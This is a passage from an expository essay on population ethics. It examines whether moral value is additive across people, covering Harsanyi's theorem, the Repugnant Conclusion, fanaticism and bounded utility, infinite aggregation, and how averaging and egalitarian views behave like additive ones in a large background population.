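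Giving up independence also has attractions. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2003), in *The axiomatic approach to population ethics*, describe formulas that avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that enough lives barely worth living are better than any number of excellent ones. But these formulas violate what they call "an important independence condition".

### Harsanyi's argument from risk

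Five years before Debreu's theorem, the economist John Harsanyi derived a sum without assuming separability between people. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) gives a modern version of his result. It assumes that each person ranks gambles by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of numbers attached to the outcomes, and that society does too. It also assumes the Pareto principle. If everyone is indifferent between two options, society should be too, and if some people prefer one and nobody prefers the other, society should prefer it. Society's utility must then be a sum of individual utilities with positive weights, plus a constant.

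A case with two people shows how premises about risk lead to additive values. Outcome P gives Ann a utility of 10 and Ben 0, Q gives Ann 0 and Ben 10, and R gives them 5 each. A coin toss between P and Q gives each of them an expected utility of 5, so both are indifferent between the toss and R. By the Pareto principle, the toss and R are equally good. Society also ranks gambles by expected utility, so the toss is worth the average of P and Q, and so is R. If P and Q are equally good, R is no better than either, which rules out the egalitarian view that R is better. Similar reasoning about other gambles shows that society's utility is linear in everyone's utility.

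Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much weight one person's utility gets relative to another's. We can multiply all of Ann's utilities by ten and divide her weight by ten without changing how Ann or society ranks anything. We need some other way to tell whether a benefit to Ann is as large as a benefit to Ben.

The theorem also leaves open how utility relates to welfare. A person's utilities represent how they rank gambles, and they might be cautious about gambles with their own welfare. If everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare and everyone has equal weight, Harsanyi's sum is Σ√w, the prioritarian formula used earlier rather than the total one. Both formulas are additive, so the relation between utility and welfare affects what is summed more than whether values are additive.

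Harsanyi's premises also don't cover choices that change who exists. One natural extension asks what you would choose from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which person you will be or whether you will exist at all. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, finds that what the veil implies depends on how good or bad a chance of not existing is for a person, and people who agree with Harsanyi about everything else can disagree about that.

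*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) avoids the problem by considering only benefits to people who are certain to exist. It opens with a choice between two gambles, shown here with two equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble f | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Bob 7, no Ann |
| Gamble g | Ann 1, Bob 9 | Bob 1, no Ann |

Ann's prospects are the same under f and g. Bob exists whatever happens, and g is better for him, because it gives him an even chance of 1 or 9, while f gives him an even chance of 1 or 7. But someone who maximises the expected average should choose f, because its expected average is 4 and g's is only 3. Under g, Bob gets his 9 in the state where Ann's low welfare pulls down the average. The expected total is higher for g, at 5.5 compared with 4.5 for f. We can object to averaging here without any view about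 whether existing is good for Ann.

The economist Peter Diamond attacked Harsanyi's premise that society should rank gambles by expected utility. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine, and giving it to Ann would be as good as giving it to Ben. Expected utility then implies that tossing a coin for the medicine is as good as handing it to Ann. Diamond thought the coin toss was better, because it gives Ben a fair chance.

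A common reply is that this description of the outcomes leaves something out. Losing a fair toss differs from being passed over, and if being passed over is bad for Ben, his utility should be lower when Ann simply gets the medicine. Harsanyi's sum can then account for the unfairness. But perhaps unfairness can make an outcome worse without being worse for anyone. If so, two outcomes can be equally good for each person but not equally good overall, and the Pareto principle is false. Harsanyi's defenders therefore have to treat fairness as part of how well people's lives go, which is plausible in many cases but not obviously in all.

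Diamond's objection gives less support to the view that distant places matter to our choices. Ann and Ben are both affected by who gets the medicine, so someone who insists on a fair toss between them can still ignore the ancient Egyptians. They can even rank outcomes that are certain by adding up welfare. The objection weakens one argument for additivity but doesn't give us a reason to prefer a particular holistic view.

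### How much independence do these cases support?

People who know little about distant places would find additive values convenient, because they would only need to know about what their choices affect. But this doesn't show that additive values are correct. If equality between planets matters, someone who can't observe the other planets may reasonably follow a simpler rule, but their ignorance gives them no reason to stop caring about equality. The Egyptology objection would be weak if it were only a complaint about missing information. Beckstead's story is better because the leaders learn about the earlier people without having to look for them, and the discovery still seems irrelevant to whether they should build the system.

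Tarsney and colleagues don't think everyone who rejects Egyptology must accept full separability. They describe an egalitarian who objects to inequality only between people with some significant relationship, such as trading partners or members of the same political community. This person may think it bad to create someone who would be much worse off than the rest of their community. That judgment depends on people the choice doesn't affect, so it violates separability, but it isn't absurd in the way consulting an Egyptologist is.

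Significant relationships don't divide people into separate groups. You have one with your parents, they have one with theirs, and a chain of these relationships could lead back to someone in ancient Egypt who has no significant relationship with you. So it would be hard to divide human history into periods or communities that we could value one by one. Planets that have never had contact are easier to value separately, since no such chain connects them.

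Similarity isn't like this, because two civilisations can resemble each other without any contact. Someone who values variety has to accept that finding our music in the ruins of an unrelated civilisation would make our own composing less valuable. This is a version of the Egyptology objection, but some people will find it easier to accept than the original, because the earlier music at least affects whether ours is new, while how well the Egyptians lived doesn't affect what a new child's life would be like.

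Independence also has problems when it applies to gambles. Wilkinson presents an argument by Russell that uses the St Petersburg game, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without limit. Suppose we can choose between a ticket that lets us play if a coin lands heads and one that lets us play if it lands tails. The tickets are equally good. Now suppose we are unsure how much value there was in ancient Egypt, and the amount exactly matches what the heads ticket would pay.

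- With the heads ticket, the total is 0 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on.
- With the tails ticket, it is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on.

The tails ticket is now clearly better, since the two lists differ only in their first entry. We can't consistently say that the tickets are equally good by themselves, that tails is better in this case, and that Egypt never matters. Wilkinson thinks a careful version of the Egyptology argument about gambles survives this problem. Even so, the asteroid story seemed to support independence just as strongly for gambles as for certain outcomes, but for gambles the principle must have exceptions. So anyone who accepts it for certain outcomes because it seems obvious should be a little less confident.

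A preference for simple theories could also lead a reflective person towards additive values. Beckstead compares moral theorising to fitting a curve to noisy data. The more error we expect in our intuitions about particular cases, the more we should rely on general standards such as simplicity. A sum with one fixed rule for every life or region is simpler than a formula with separate terms for variety, equality and the shape of history. But the average is about as simple as the total, so a preference for simplicity leads to additivity only for someone who has already rejected averaging. The main reason to reject averaging is the intuition about the Egyptians.

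## Why might reflection lead away from additive values?

Additive values also have implications that many people can't accept. If each good life adds a fixed amount of value, enough lives barely worth living can outweigh any finite number of excellent lives, and a tiny chance of a large enough future can outweigh any certain benefit. If the universe is infinite, the sum may not exist.

### Enough lives barely worth living

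Ten billion people with wonderful lives, each at welfare 100, would have a trillion units of welfare between them. Two trillion people at welfare 1 would have twice as much, so on the total view their world is better, although each of their lives is barely worth living. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion, and for many people it is the strongest reason to doubt total utilitarianism.

A critical level can avoid it. If c is 5, each life at 1 subtracts 4 units, so no number of these lives could be as good as the ten billion wonderful ones. But lives at 1 are still good for the people who live them. With this critical level, adding 27 such people makes the world worse by 108 units, while adding one person in agony, at −100, makes it worse by only 105. So it would be better to create the person in agony than the 27 people with good lives. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called this kind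 of result the Sadistic Conclusion.

Every formula of the form Σ f(w) has to assign some value to a life barely worth living. If that value is positive, enough such lives outweigh any population. If it is negative, enough of them are worse than any given number of lives in agony. We could set f to zero for the whole range of barely good lives, but then it wouldn't matter if a million people moved from the bottom of that range to the top.

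Averaging welfare avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, since a huge population at welfare 1 has an average of 1. But on the average view, adding one bad life to ten good ones can be better than adding two mildly good lives, which is a case of the Sadistic Conclusion. We could instead multiply the average by N/(N + 10 billion), a factor that rises towards 1 as the population N grows. Ten billion wonderful lives at welfare 100 then score 50, and no population at welfare 1 scores more than 1. In a very large population, though, adding people barely changes this factor, so the formula also leads to the Sadistic Conclusion.

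### Why no formula avoids every bad conclusion

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng gave an early argument that the Repugnant Conclusion is hard to avoid on any view. One version of this argument has two steps.

1. Start with the ten billion people at 100. Raise each of them to 101 and add ten trillion people at 1. Everyone who already existed is better off, and the newcomers have lives worth living, so this looks like an improvement.
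2. Now give everyone 2. Total welfare rises from about 11 trillion to about 20 trillion, the average rises too, and inequality disappears. This also looks like an improvement.

If both steps are improvements, about ten trillion lives at welfare level 2 are better than ten billion at level 100. A person can accept both steps without assuming that value is a sum. Someone who judges populations by their average welfare can reject the first step, because it lowers the average from 100 to about 1.1. But they must then accept that a change can be bad even though it benefits everyone who already exists and creates only people with good lives.

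Arrhenius proved a series of theorems from weaker assumptions. One of the strongest uses five conditions, which are roughly these:

- A perfectly equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other.
- There is some number of people whose large losses a slight gain to one person can't outweigh.
- Gains to enough worse-off people can outweigh a slight loss to one better-off person.
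- There is some number of terrible lives that is no better to add than any number of good ones.
- There is some number of excellent lives that is at least as good to add as any number of barely good lives together with certain terrible ones.

No transitive ranking of populations satisfies all five conditions if the scale of welfare is fine enough. (A ranking is transitive if A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C.) Total utilitarians have to reject the last condition, and people who average welfare or set a positive critical level have to reject the fourth.

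The theorems make the Repugnant Conclusion a weaker objection to additivity, since every rival view also has an implication that looks bad. Some philosophers, including Michael Huemer, accept the conclusion and distrust our intuitions against it, because nobody can really imagine trillions of lives. This reply is less helpful to someone who sets a critical level of 5, because the sadistic example above involves only 28 people, a number we can imagine. These puzzles therefore give more reason to doubt the choice of f than the decision to add.

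### Tiny chances of enormous futures

Gambles cause a different problem. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) describes a choice between giving $2,000 to one of two charities. One will certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other funds research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future, and your donation might allow infinitely many blissful lives to exist. Even if the chance of that is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, the research has the higher expected value on the total view.

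Additive values can lead to fanaticism even when the number of lives is finite. *Fanaticism* is the claim that for any certain good, and any probability above zero, there is some finite good so large that a chance of it at that probability is better. This follows if value is a sum with no upper limit and we maximise its expectation, because a chance p of V has a higher expected value than a certain v whenever V is greater than v/p.

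Fanaticism is hard to reject because rejecting it has other consequences, as *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows. On your deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. You accept 50,000 swaps and die that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working.

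Each swap looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory is fanatical (they say "reckless"), implies that "better than" is not transitive, or is *timid*. A timid theory sometimes rules out accepting a slightly lower probability of winning, however large the prize becomes.

A bounded view is timid if we maximise expected value. Suppose y years are worth y/(y + 1). You would then accept the first three swaps, which bring you to 1,000 years with probability 0.997. You would refuse the fourth, even if the devil offered a trillion years instead of 10,000, because 1,000 years are already worth more than 99.9% of the limit.

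Beckstead and Thomas point out that if one instead ignores probabilities below some threshold, creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

### What a limit on value costs

The most important cost of timidity here is that it makes our choices depend on places we can't affect. Suppose a distant galaxy contains n people if some unknown fact about the universe holds, which has probability p. We can choose between two projects:

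- **B** creates n people here with a much smaller probability q, and only if the distant people don't exist.
- **C** creates N people here whenever the distant people exist.

Beckstead and Thomas show that on any timid view, there are cases in which project C is no better than B, even though C offers a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability. This can happen on a bounded view if n lives already bring the universe within a trillionth of the limit on value. C can then only improve a universe that is almost perfect, while B creates people in one that would otherwise have none.

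The Egyptology objection also applies to people who reject fanaticism, because they can't entirely escape long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are nearly certain that the past was wonderful too, but there is a remote chance that earlier generations faked the records to hide a terrible past. On a bounded view, a policy that helps a few people only if the records were faked might be better than one that helps everyone if they are genuine, because value is scarce only if the past was terrible.

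Wilkinson also argues from our uncertainty about the ancient Indus Valley. He supposes that we know so little about how well its people lived that extremely good and extremely bad totals both have a substantial probability. When we add this uncertainty to a long shot and to a safe option, the long shot can become at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some levels. Almost everyone agrees that the long shot is then better. But suppose that research could tell us exactly how those people lived. If we reject fanaticism and ignore known facts about the distant past, we would then say that the long shot is no better, whatever the research found. So we would judge the long shot better now, while knowing that we would judge it no better after the research.

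In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) replies that fanatics have the same problem. They rank some gambles, such as the St Petersburg game, above every prize those gambles can give. If two such games are played independently and the second has slightly larger prizes, the second is better. But its prize will be finite, so a fanatic who learned only that prize would wish they had chosen the first game.

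Wilkinson later distinguished the two cases by observing that each possible discovery about the Indus Valley leaves us with the same pair of options, with the same amount added to every outcome. In Russell's case, each possible result leaves a different pair. The distinction is real, but it only partly restores the argument. The argument's force came from the oddity of knowing what you will conclude but being unable to conclude it now, and Russell's fanatic is in that position too.

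Russell also describes a bounded view on which distant places never matter. It gives our region one bounded score and the rest of the universe another, then adds them. This is additive between regions, and the regions remain independent even for gambles. But a region's score can get so close to its limit that no further improvement there could make up for a serious loss elsewhere, and moving happy people from one region to another can change the value of the world. The view also requires a fixed number of regions. If every new galaxy had its own score with the same limit, the total would have no limit and fanaticism would return.

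Fanaticism has troubling implications even for people who don't mind long shots. If some finite prize makes a tiny chance worth taking, an infinite prize does too, so Beckstead and Thomas conclude that fanatics must prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. They also argue that being uncertain about ethics doesn't easily avoid these implications, because if we handle that uncertainty by maximising expected utility, any credence in fanaticism makes us act like fanatics.

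Our intuitions about tiny probabilities may be unreliable. Wilkinson cites evidence that jurors are as likely to convict on a fingerprint match with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on one with a rate of 1 in a million. People who can't tell these apart aren't reliable judges of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. This weakens the case against fanaticism, but it doesn't solve the St Petersburg problems, because those arise from the mathematics.

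### The exponential case

There is a way to put an upper limit on utility and still ignore most of what happens elsewhere. Let S be the sum of value over all regions, and rank gambles by the expected value of

U = 1 − exp(−αS),

where exp(x) is e to the power x and α is a positive constant. Since U rises with S, the ranking of certain outcomes is still additive. Since U never reaches 1, no tiny chance of a vast future can outweigh every certain good.

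Maximising expected U is the same as minimising the expected value of exp(−αS). Write X for the value of the region we affect and Z for the value of everything else, so that S = X + Z. The exponential of a sum is a product, and when two quantities are independent, the expectation of their product is the product of their expectations. So

E[exp(−αS)] = E[exp(−αX)] × E[exp(−αZ)].

The last factor is the same whatever we choose, so it multiplies every option's score by the same positive number and can't change their order. More regions only add more factors.

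The person who scored G galaxies at G/(G + 1) preferred one galaxy for certain to an even chance of three or none, but switched to the gamble when a hundred more galaxies existed anyway. Under the exponential formula with α = 1, where lower scores are better, the sure galaxy scores 0.368 and the gamble 0.525. A hundred extra galaxies multiply both scores by exp(−100), so the sure galaxy is still the better choice.

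Russell uses a version of this formula, −2⁻ⁿ for n happy lives, to show that someone with a bounded view can ignore a known background. Someone who adds up outcomes, maximises expected utility and ignores the known past can use only a linear or exponential utility function, assuming the function is continuous and increases with S.

The exponential option requires extreme caution. With α = 1, a 50% chance of any number of galaxies, however large, and otherwise nothing, is worth less than 0.7 of a galaxy for certain. Making α a billion times smaller raises that limit to 0.7 billion galaxies, but the same problem remains at the larger scale.

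This caution does not fade when there are many independent gambles. Suppose a thousand regions each offer the choice between one galaxy for certain and an even chance of three or none. Taking every gamble yields about 1,500 galaxies on average, with less than one chance in 10²⁴ of getting fewer than the 1,000 guaranteed by refusing them all. But with α = 1 we would still refuse them all, because the score for a thousand regions is a product of a thousand identical factors.

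U also has no lower limit. It falls exponentially as S becomes more negative, so very unlikely disasters dominate our choices. The table shows how large an unlikely loss has to be before it is worse than a certain loss of 10 units, starting from S = 0.

| Probability of the loss | Linear utility | Exponential utility, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 17 |
| 1 in a million | 10 million | 24 |
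| 1 in a billion | 10 billion | 31 |

This is fanaticism about bad outcomes, and it is far more extreme than the linear kind. Russell proves more generally that anyone who ignores the known background must be fanatical about good outcomes, bad outcomes or both, given some plausible assumptions about gambles and about how gains in one region can offset losses in another.

The independence is limited too. It covers only regions whose outcomes are uncorrelated with ours, so the formula doesn't solve Beckstead and Thomas's problem, in which the distant people exist exactly when project C succeeds. It also requires E[exp(−αZ)] to be finite. If very bad totals elsewhere are too likely, that expectation is infinite, so every option has an infinitely bad score and the formula can't rank them. This happens with the distribution Wilkinson uses for the Indus Valley.

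Finally, caution about the total can worsen everyone's prospects. Suppose that under one plan, a coin toss gives Ann and Ben either 10 each or nothing. Under a second plan, Ann gets 9 if the coin lands heads, Ben gets 9 if it lands tails, and the other gets nothing. Both have better prospects under the first plan, but the exponential formula with α = 1 favors the second because it guarantees a total of 9, while the first risks a total of zero. This choice violates Harsanyi's Pareto principle, so someone who was led to additive values by his argument can't easily adopt the formula afterwards.

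### When the sum is infinite

All of this assumes that S is a number. Wilkinson notes in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* that, according to current physics, our universe is probably infinite and contains infinitely many happy and unhappy lives. Its total value is then positive infinity plus negative infinity, which is undefined. If we save a life, the total is still undefined, so we can't say the world is better.

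When a choice affects only finitely many lives, a simple fix is to ignore everything that is the same in both worlds and add up the differences. People who average can't do this, because no finite change moves the average of an infinite population. The fix may be all we need if, as on some cosmological models, only a finite part of the universe lies in our future. But Wilkinson suspects that almost every practical choice makes differences that continue forever.

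To compare worlds like that, he starts with a method called expansionism. Imagine two worlds, each with an endless row of planets. In the first, each planet produces a happy life at regular intervals forever, while in the second, each planet produces only one happy life. Both totals are infinite, but expansionism compares the worlds by choosing a point in space and time and adding up all the value within distance r of it. The sum grows in proportion to r² in the first world and to r in the second. Wherever we start, the first world's sum eventually moves ahead and stays ahead, so we can call that world better.

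Expansionism is impartial in one sense, since swapping the welfare of two people at different places makes no difference. But moving infinitely many people can change the ranking. Suppose a civilisation has one birth a year forever, and each person has welfare 1. In a second history, the same people are born one every two years and have welfare 1.5. Everyone is better off in the second history, but after T years it contains only 0.75T units of welfare while the first contains T, so expansionism ranks the first higher.

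We also can't solve the problem by ignoring where and when people live and looking only at how many have each level of welfare. In an infinite world with exactly one person at every whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative, giving everyone one more unit would still leave exactly one person at every level. So we can't hold both that it doesn't matter who is who, which makes the two worlds equally good, and that benefiting everyone is an improvement, which makes the second world better.

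Even a weaker kind of impartiality, which requires only that a ranking of worlds not change when we permute welfare among people, causes problems in infinite populations. Russell cites the philosopher Amanda Askell's result that no such ranking can be complete and also count whatever is better for everyone as better. So one has to leave some worlds unranked, give up one of the two principles, or let position in space and time matter.

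Letting position matter conflicts with physics. Wilkinson imagines a planet called Erid, whose civilisation will last forever. If you visit instead of passing by, your spacecraft sets the planet moving very slightly, which makes no difference to anyone's life. But the moving planet gets further from any fixed starting point, so each expanding region contains a little less of its history, and expansionism ranks the world where you visit lower. People on the moving planet would see themselves as at rest and the other version of Erid as moving, so they would rank the two worlds the other way round.

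Under special relativity, nothing settles who is right, because there is no absolute state of rest and observers in relative motion disagree about distances, durations and which events are simultaneous. If the two versions of Erid moved relative to each other at four-fifths of the speed of light, each would measure the other's clocks as running at three-fifths of the normal rate. We could say that which world is better depends on the judge's speed, but Wilkinson finds it absurd that someone could make a world better by speeding up.

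Wilkinson solves this by replacing ordinary distance with the spacetime interval, which in one dimension of space is Δx² − Δt², in units where light has speed 1. All observers agree on this quantity. But the points within a given interval of a starting point form a region of infinite volume, which can contain infinite value. So he chooses a starting point in the decision-maker's past. Only a finite part of each region then lies in the decision-maker's future, and the options can differ only within that future. The differences now have a finite sum at every stage, and the two versions of Erid are equally good.

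Wilkinson conjectures that the method works in most realistic spacetimes curved by gravity. It makes a form of aggregation compatible with relativity, but it does not resolve the conflict between position and welfare. The new rule still ranks the civilisation with a birth every two years below the one with a birth every year, although everyone in the first is better off.

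## Do non-additive values behave additively in a large universe?

On the average view, and on many other holistic views, the best option can depend on people we can't affect. Yet these views often differ less from additive ones in a larger universe. Tarsney and Thomas prove that when the background population is large enough, several non-additive views rank our options in the same way as some additive view.

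### Averages in a crowded universe

Suppose we can create either 10 people with welfare 10 or 1,000 people with welfare 6. If nobody else ever exists, the small group is better on the average view. Now add z background people whose average welfare is 5. The average over everyone is then

- 5 + 50/(10 + z) with the small group
- 5 + 1,000/(1,000 + z) with the large group.

The 50 comes from ten people who are each 5 units above the background average, and the 1,000 from a thousand people who are each 1 unit above it. With 42 background people, the small group is still slightly better (5.962 versus 5.960). With 43, the large group is better (5.959 versus 5.943), and it stays better however many more background people we add.

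The numbers 50 and 1,000 are also the values of the two groups on the critical-level formula Σ(w − c), with c set at 5. This holds generally. If the background population Z has average welfare c, adding a group X raises the overall average by V(X)/(|X| + |Z|), where V(X) is the group's critical-level value and |X| is the number of people in it. When Z is far larger than either group, we divide both values by almost the same number, so the group with the higher critical-level value wins. For any X with a higher critical-level value than Y, Tarsney and Thomas show that the average view also favours X once

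|Z| > (|X|·V(Y) − |Y|·V(X)) / (V(X) − V(Y)).

With the large group as X and the small group as Y, the right-hand side is (50,000 − 10,000)/950, or about 42.1, which matches the direct calculation.

The background average sets the critical level. If it were 8, each of the thousand people would lower the average, and the small group would be better in a universe of any size. If it is zero, the average view approaches total utilitarianism. In the earlier choice between raising ten billion people from 1 to 2 and adding n people at 1.5, no n was large enough to make adding people better on the average view. With ten trillion background people at an average of zero, adding people is better once n exceeds about 6.68 billion, which is almost the same threshold as on the total view.

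However large the background population is, some choices are too large for non-additive values to behave additively. Carl Shulman, who sketched the idea on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2014), considers adding n people whose welfare is w above the average of p background people. The average rises by wn/(n + p). While n is tiny compared with p, doubling n almost doubles the gain. Once n equals p, the gain is already half its maximum of w, and doubling n again raises it only to two thirds of w.

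Convergence is awkward for people who chose averaging to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Two trillion lives at welfare 1 have a much lower average than ten billion at 100. But if the background population has more than about 1.98 trillion people and an average welfare of zero, adding the two trillion is better on the average view. If the background average is positive, the average view implies that adding enough people with barely good lives is worse than adding any given number of people with terrible ones. An additive view has only one of these implications because its critical level is fixed, while averaging has both, in different universes.

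### Variable value and equality

The formula that multiplies average welfare by N/(N + 10 billion) belongs to a family called variable-value views. As the population grows, the factor approaches its limit and only the average matters, so these views converge to the same critical-level view as averaging does. No general formula gives the background size required, because the factor can approach its limit as slowly as we like. But if the total view and the relevant critical-level view favour the same option, the threshold for averaging is enough for any view that multiplies the average by such a factor. Both views favour the large group in the example above, so 43 background people are enough.

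Egalitarian views change more strikingly. Suppose we value a population at its total welfare minus N/4 times the average welfare gap between two people picked at random, where N is the population size and the same person may be picked twice. We can give two people either 5 each or 2 and 8. If nobody else exists, the equal division is worth 10 and the unequal one 8.5.

If we now add n background people, half at welfare 0 and half at 10, anyone between 0 and 10 is on average 5 units away from them. Moving our two people within that range therefore doesn't change their average distance from the background. It changes only the gap between the two of them, which is one gap among a vast number. The equal division is now better by 3/(n + 2) units. With a billion background people, that is about three billionths of a unit, so giving the person at 8 an extra thousandth of a unit would make the unequal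 division better.

The egalitarian still gives extra weight to people who are badly off compared with the background. With this formula, one more unit of welfare counts as 1.5 for someone below 0, 1 for someone between 0 and 10, and 0.5 for someone above 10. The background is so large that nothing we do changes these weights noticeably, so the egalitarian ranks options by a prioritarian sum. Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for many measures of inequality, provided the proportion of background people at each level of welfare stays fixed as the background population grows.

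They also consider views that rank people from worst-off to best-off and give less weight to those who are better off. If the weights level off above zero, the view converges with total utilitarianism, as long as nobody we affect is worse off than everyone in the background.

The exception is geometric rank-discounting, which gives the kth worst-off person a weight of βᵏ, with β between 0 and 1, so the weights shrink towards zero. Let β be 0.9 and suppose 86 people already exist, all at welfare 100. Adding two people at 99 is then better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000, because the person at 1,000 ranks 88th and has a weight below 1 in 10,000. As the background population grows, this view converges with critical-level leximin, which is separable but not additive. Rank-discounting also implies that adding one person just below the best-off can do so much harm that no number of even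 better lives could make up for it. Tarsney and Thomas call this the Snobbish Conclusion and think it "seems crazy".

A value that rewards variety can also behave additively, though for a different reason. If a copy of a civilisation is worth a tenth of the original, and every civilisation we could build already exists somewhere, then each one we build adds a tenth of its full value. But this requires a universe that already contains everything we might make, which is a much stronger condition than a large population.

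### How large is the real background?

Tarsney and Thomas estimate the number of mammals that have lived since the dinosaurs died out by assuming that at least 10¹¹ were alive at any time and that a tenth of them died each year. Over 66 million years, that gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals. The true figure is probably much higher, because most wild animals die young.

| Population | Estimated size |
|---|---|
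| Humans alive now | under 10¹⁰ |
| Humans who have ever lived | about 10¹¹ |
| Mammals since the dinosaurs | at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Vertebrates in the last 500 million years | at least 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Future humans, if today's population lasts a billion years on Earth | about 10¹⁷ |
| Future lives, if we settle space and create digital minds | perhaps 10⁵² |

The past population is easily large enough to make non-additive values behave additively in choices that affect only people alive today. It may be large enough for choices about a long future on Earth, but it is tiny compared with a future population spread across the galaxies. For choices about that future, the background population would have to include aliens. The whole universe appears to be at least 154 times as large as the part we could ever reach, so if civilisations are scattered throughout it, over 99% of them are beyond our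 reach and count as background. Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident about this alien background than about past animals, since nobody knows whether any such civilisations exist.

That uncertainty matters because, as Shulman points out on Reflective Disequilibrium, someone who maximises the expected average should act as if uncertain distant populations did not exist. The same act changes the average much more in an emptier universe. Suppose the background in our first example contains either nobody or a million people with an average welfare of 5. The small group is better by 4 units if the background is empty, and the large group is better by about 0.00095 units if it is not. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance that nobody else exists makes the small group the better choice. So convergence needs a background we can be nearly certain of, and past animals provide one. Shulman adds that this reasoning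 assumes we consider only what our own act causes. If similar agents across the universe will decide as we do, and we should choose as though for all of them, our choice may no longer be small compared with the background.

We also need to know how well the background population fares. If it consists mostly of small animals that die soon after birth, its average welfare is probably close to zero and may be slightly negative. The average view would then be close to total utilitarianism, but if the average is negative, the critical level would be just below zero and adding a slightly bad life could be an improvement. If the background consists mostly of advanced alien civilisations, the average could be very high or very low. The average view therefore still faces the Egyptology objection, however large the background is.

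If the background population is infinite, finite changes don't affect the average. Tarsney and Thomas suggest comparing our options in that case by the additive view that averaging approaches as a finite background grows. This requires an average for the infinite population itself, which can depend on the order in which we count its members.

### Can we leave the background out?

One way to shrink the background is to count simple animals for less. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this conflicts with impartiality and doesn't shrink the background enough. If a mouse counts for a fiftieth of a person, as the philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested, and we treat all past mammals as mice, the background is still about 10¹⁶. Weighting them by lifespan and cortical neuron count reduces it to about 10¹³, a thousand times the present human population. Even if we ignore animals, past humans outnumber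 living ones by more than ten to one. These replies are convincing for everyday choices, but a background of 10¹³ is small compared with even the 10¹⁷ people who might live on Earth in future.

Another way is to ignore everyone our choice doesn't affect. But who is affected depends on the options, so adding an option that nobody would take can reverse the ranking of the others. Suppose 100 people with welfare 5 already exist, and creating either of our two groups would make no difference to them. If we ignore them, the small group is better. Now add a third option, which creates nobody and slightly harms those 100 people. They are now affected, so we have to count them, and the large group becomes better because 100 is more than 42.

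We could instead count only those who live in our causal future, the times and places our actions could influence. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the aim of making the world better, because an act could raise average welfare in our future while lowering it in the world as a whole. Counting this way can also set people with the same values against each other. For example, suppose an earlier and a later chooser each want the highest average welfare in their own future. The earlier one creates either a person with welfare 0, who dies before the later one chooses, or a person with welfare −1, who lives after that choice. The later one then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

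- After the person at 0, the later chooser creates one person at 6. The earlier chooser gets an average of 3.
- After the person at −1, the later chooser creates three people at 5, because this gives an average of 3.5 and the alternative gives 2.5. The earlier chooser gets 3.5 as well.

So the earlier chooser creates the bad life. Both choosers would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5, which gives the earlier chooser an average of 3.75 and the later one 5.

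This restriction also leaves some of the background in place. The wild animals living over the next century will include at least 10¹² mammals and 10¹⁴ vertebrates, and most of our choices will barely change how many live at each level of welfare. This background is large enough for non-additive values to behave additively when we choose between ordinary charities, but not when a choice could decide whether a vast future exists, which is where arguments from astronomical scale apply.

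### When the universe's value has a limit

Forethought makes a parallel argument about bounded views, on which the value of the whole universe can't exceed some limit. Humanity can change the universe only slightly, and a smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch. So even then, the value we can add should be roughly linear in the resources we control.

We can test this with the score G/(G + 1), where G is the number of flourishing galaxies. There are 20 billion galaxies within our reach and at least about three trillion beyond it. If nothing flourishes elsewhere, making all 20 billion flourish is worth hardly any more than making half of them flourish. If three trillion others flourish, it is worth 1.993 times as much, which is nearly the factor of two that a linear score would give. But if only one in a thousand of those distant galaxies flourishes, the factor is just 1.13.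 The argument therefore works only if the universe, however large, contains far more value than we could add.

It also needs the curve to straighten as the total grows. The ratio −u″/u′ measures how sharply a curve u bends relative to its slope. For the score G/(G + 1), this ratio is 2/(G + 1), which falls towards zero as G grows. For the exponential utility 1 − exp(−αS), it is α at every total. With α = 1 and S the number of flourishing galaxies, filling all 20 billion is worth only about 1.6 times as much as filling one, however much value exists elsewhere.

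Forethought's argument goes wrong here because a stretch of a curve is nearly straight only if it is short compared with the scale on which the curve bends. With G/(G + 1), that scale grows with the universe, but with exponential utility it is always 1/α. Many natural bounded views are therefore nearly linear in a large universe, but a bound alone doesn't guarantee this.

Where non-additive values do behave additively, they do so in the ratios between gains, not in the size of those gains. With three trillion flourishing galaxies elsewhere, filling all 20 billion of ours raises the score by only about two quadrillionths. Someone who cares about nothing else should still try to fill them. But as Shulman notes, someone who also cares about friendship, virtue or their own comfort may attend to those instead.

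Uncertainty about the background can push cautious people towards risk neutrality as well. In the Indus Valley argument, this effect favoured a long shot over a safe option. Wilkinson cites a result by Tarsney that extends the effect to any two options that differ in expected total value, if uncertainty about the rest of the world is wide enough. Exponential utility is again an exception, because it can't rank options under uncertainty that wide.

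### Limiting only the difference we make

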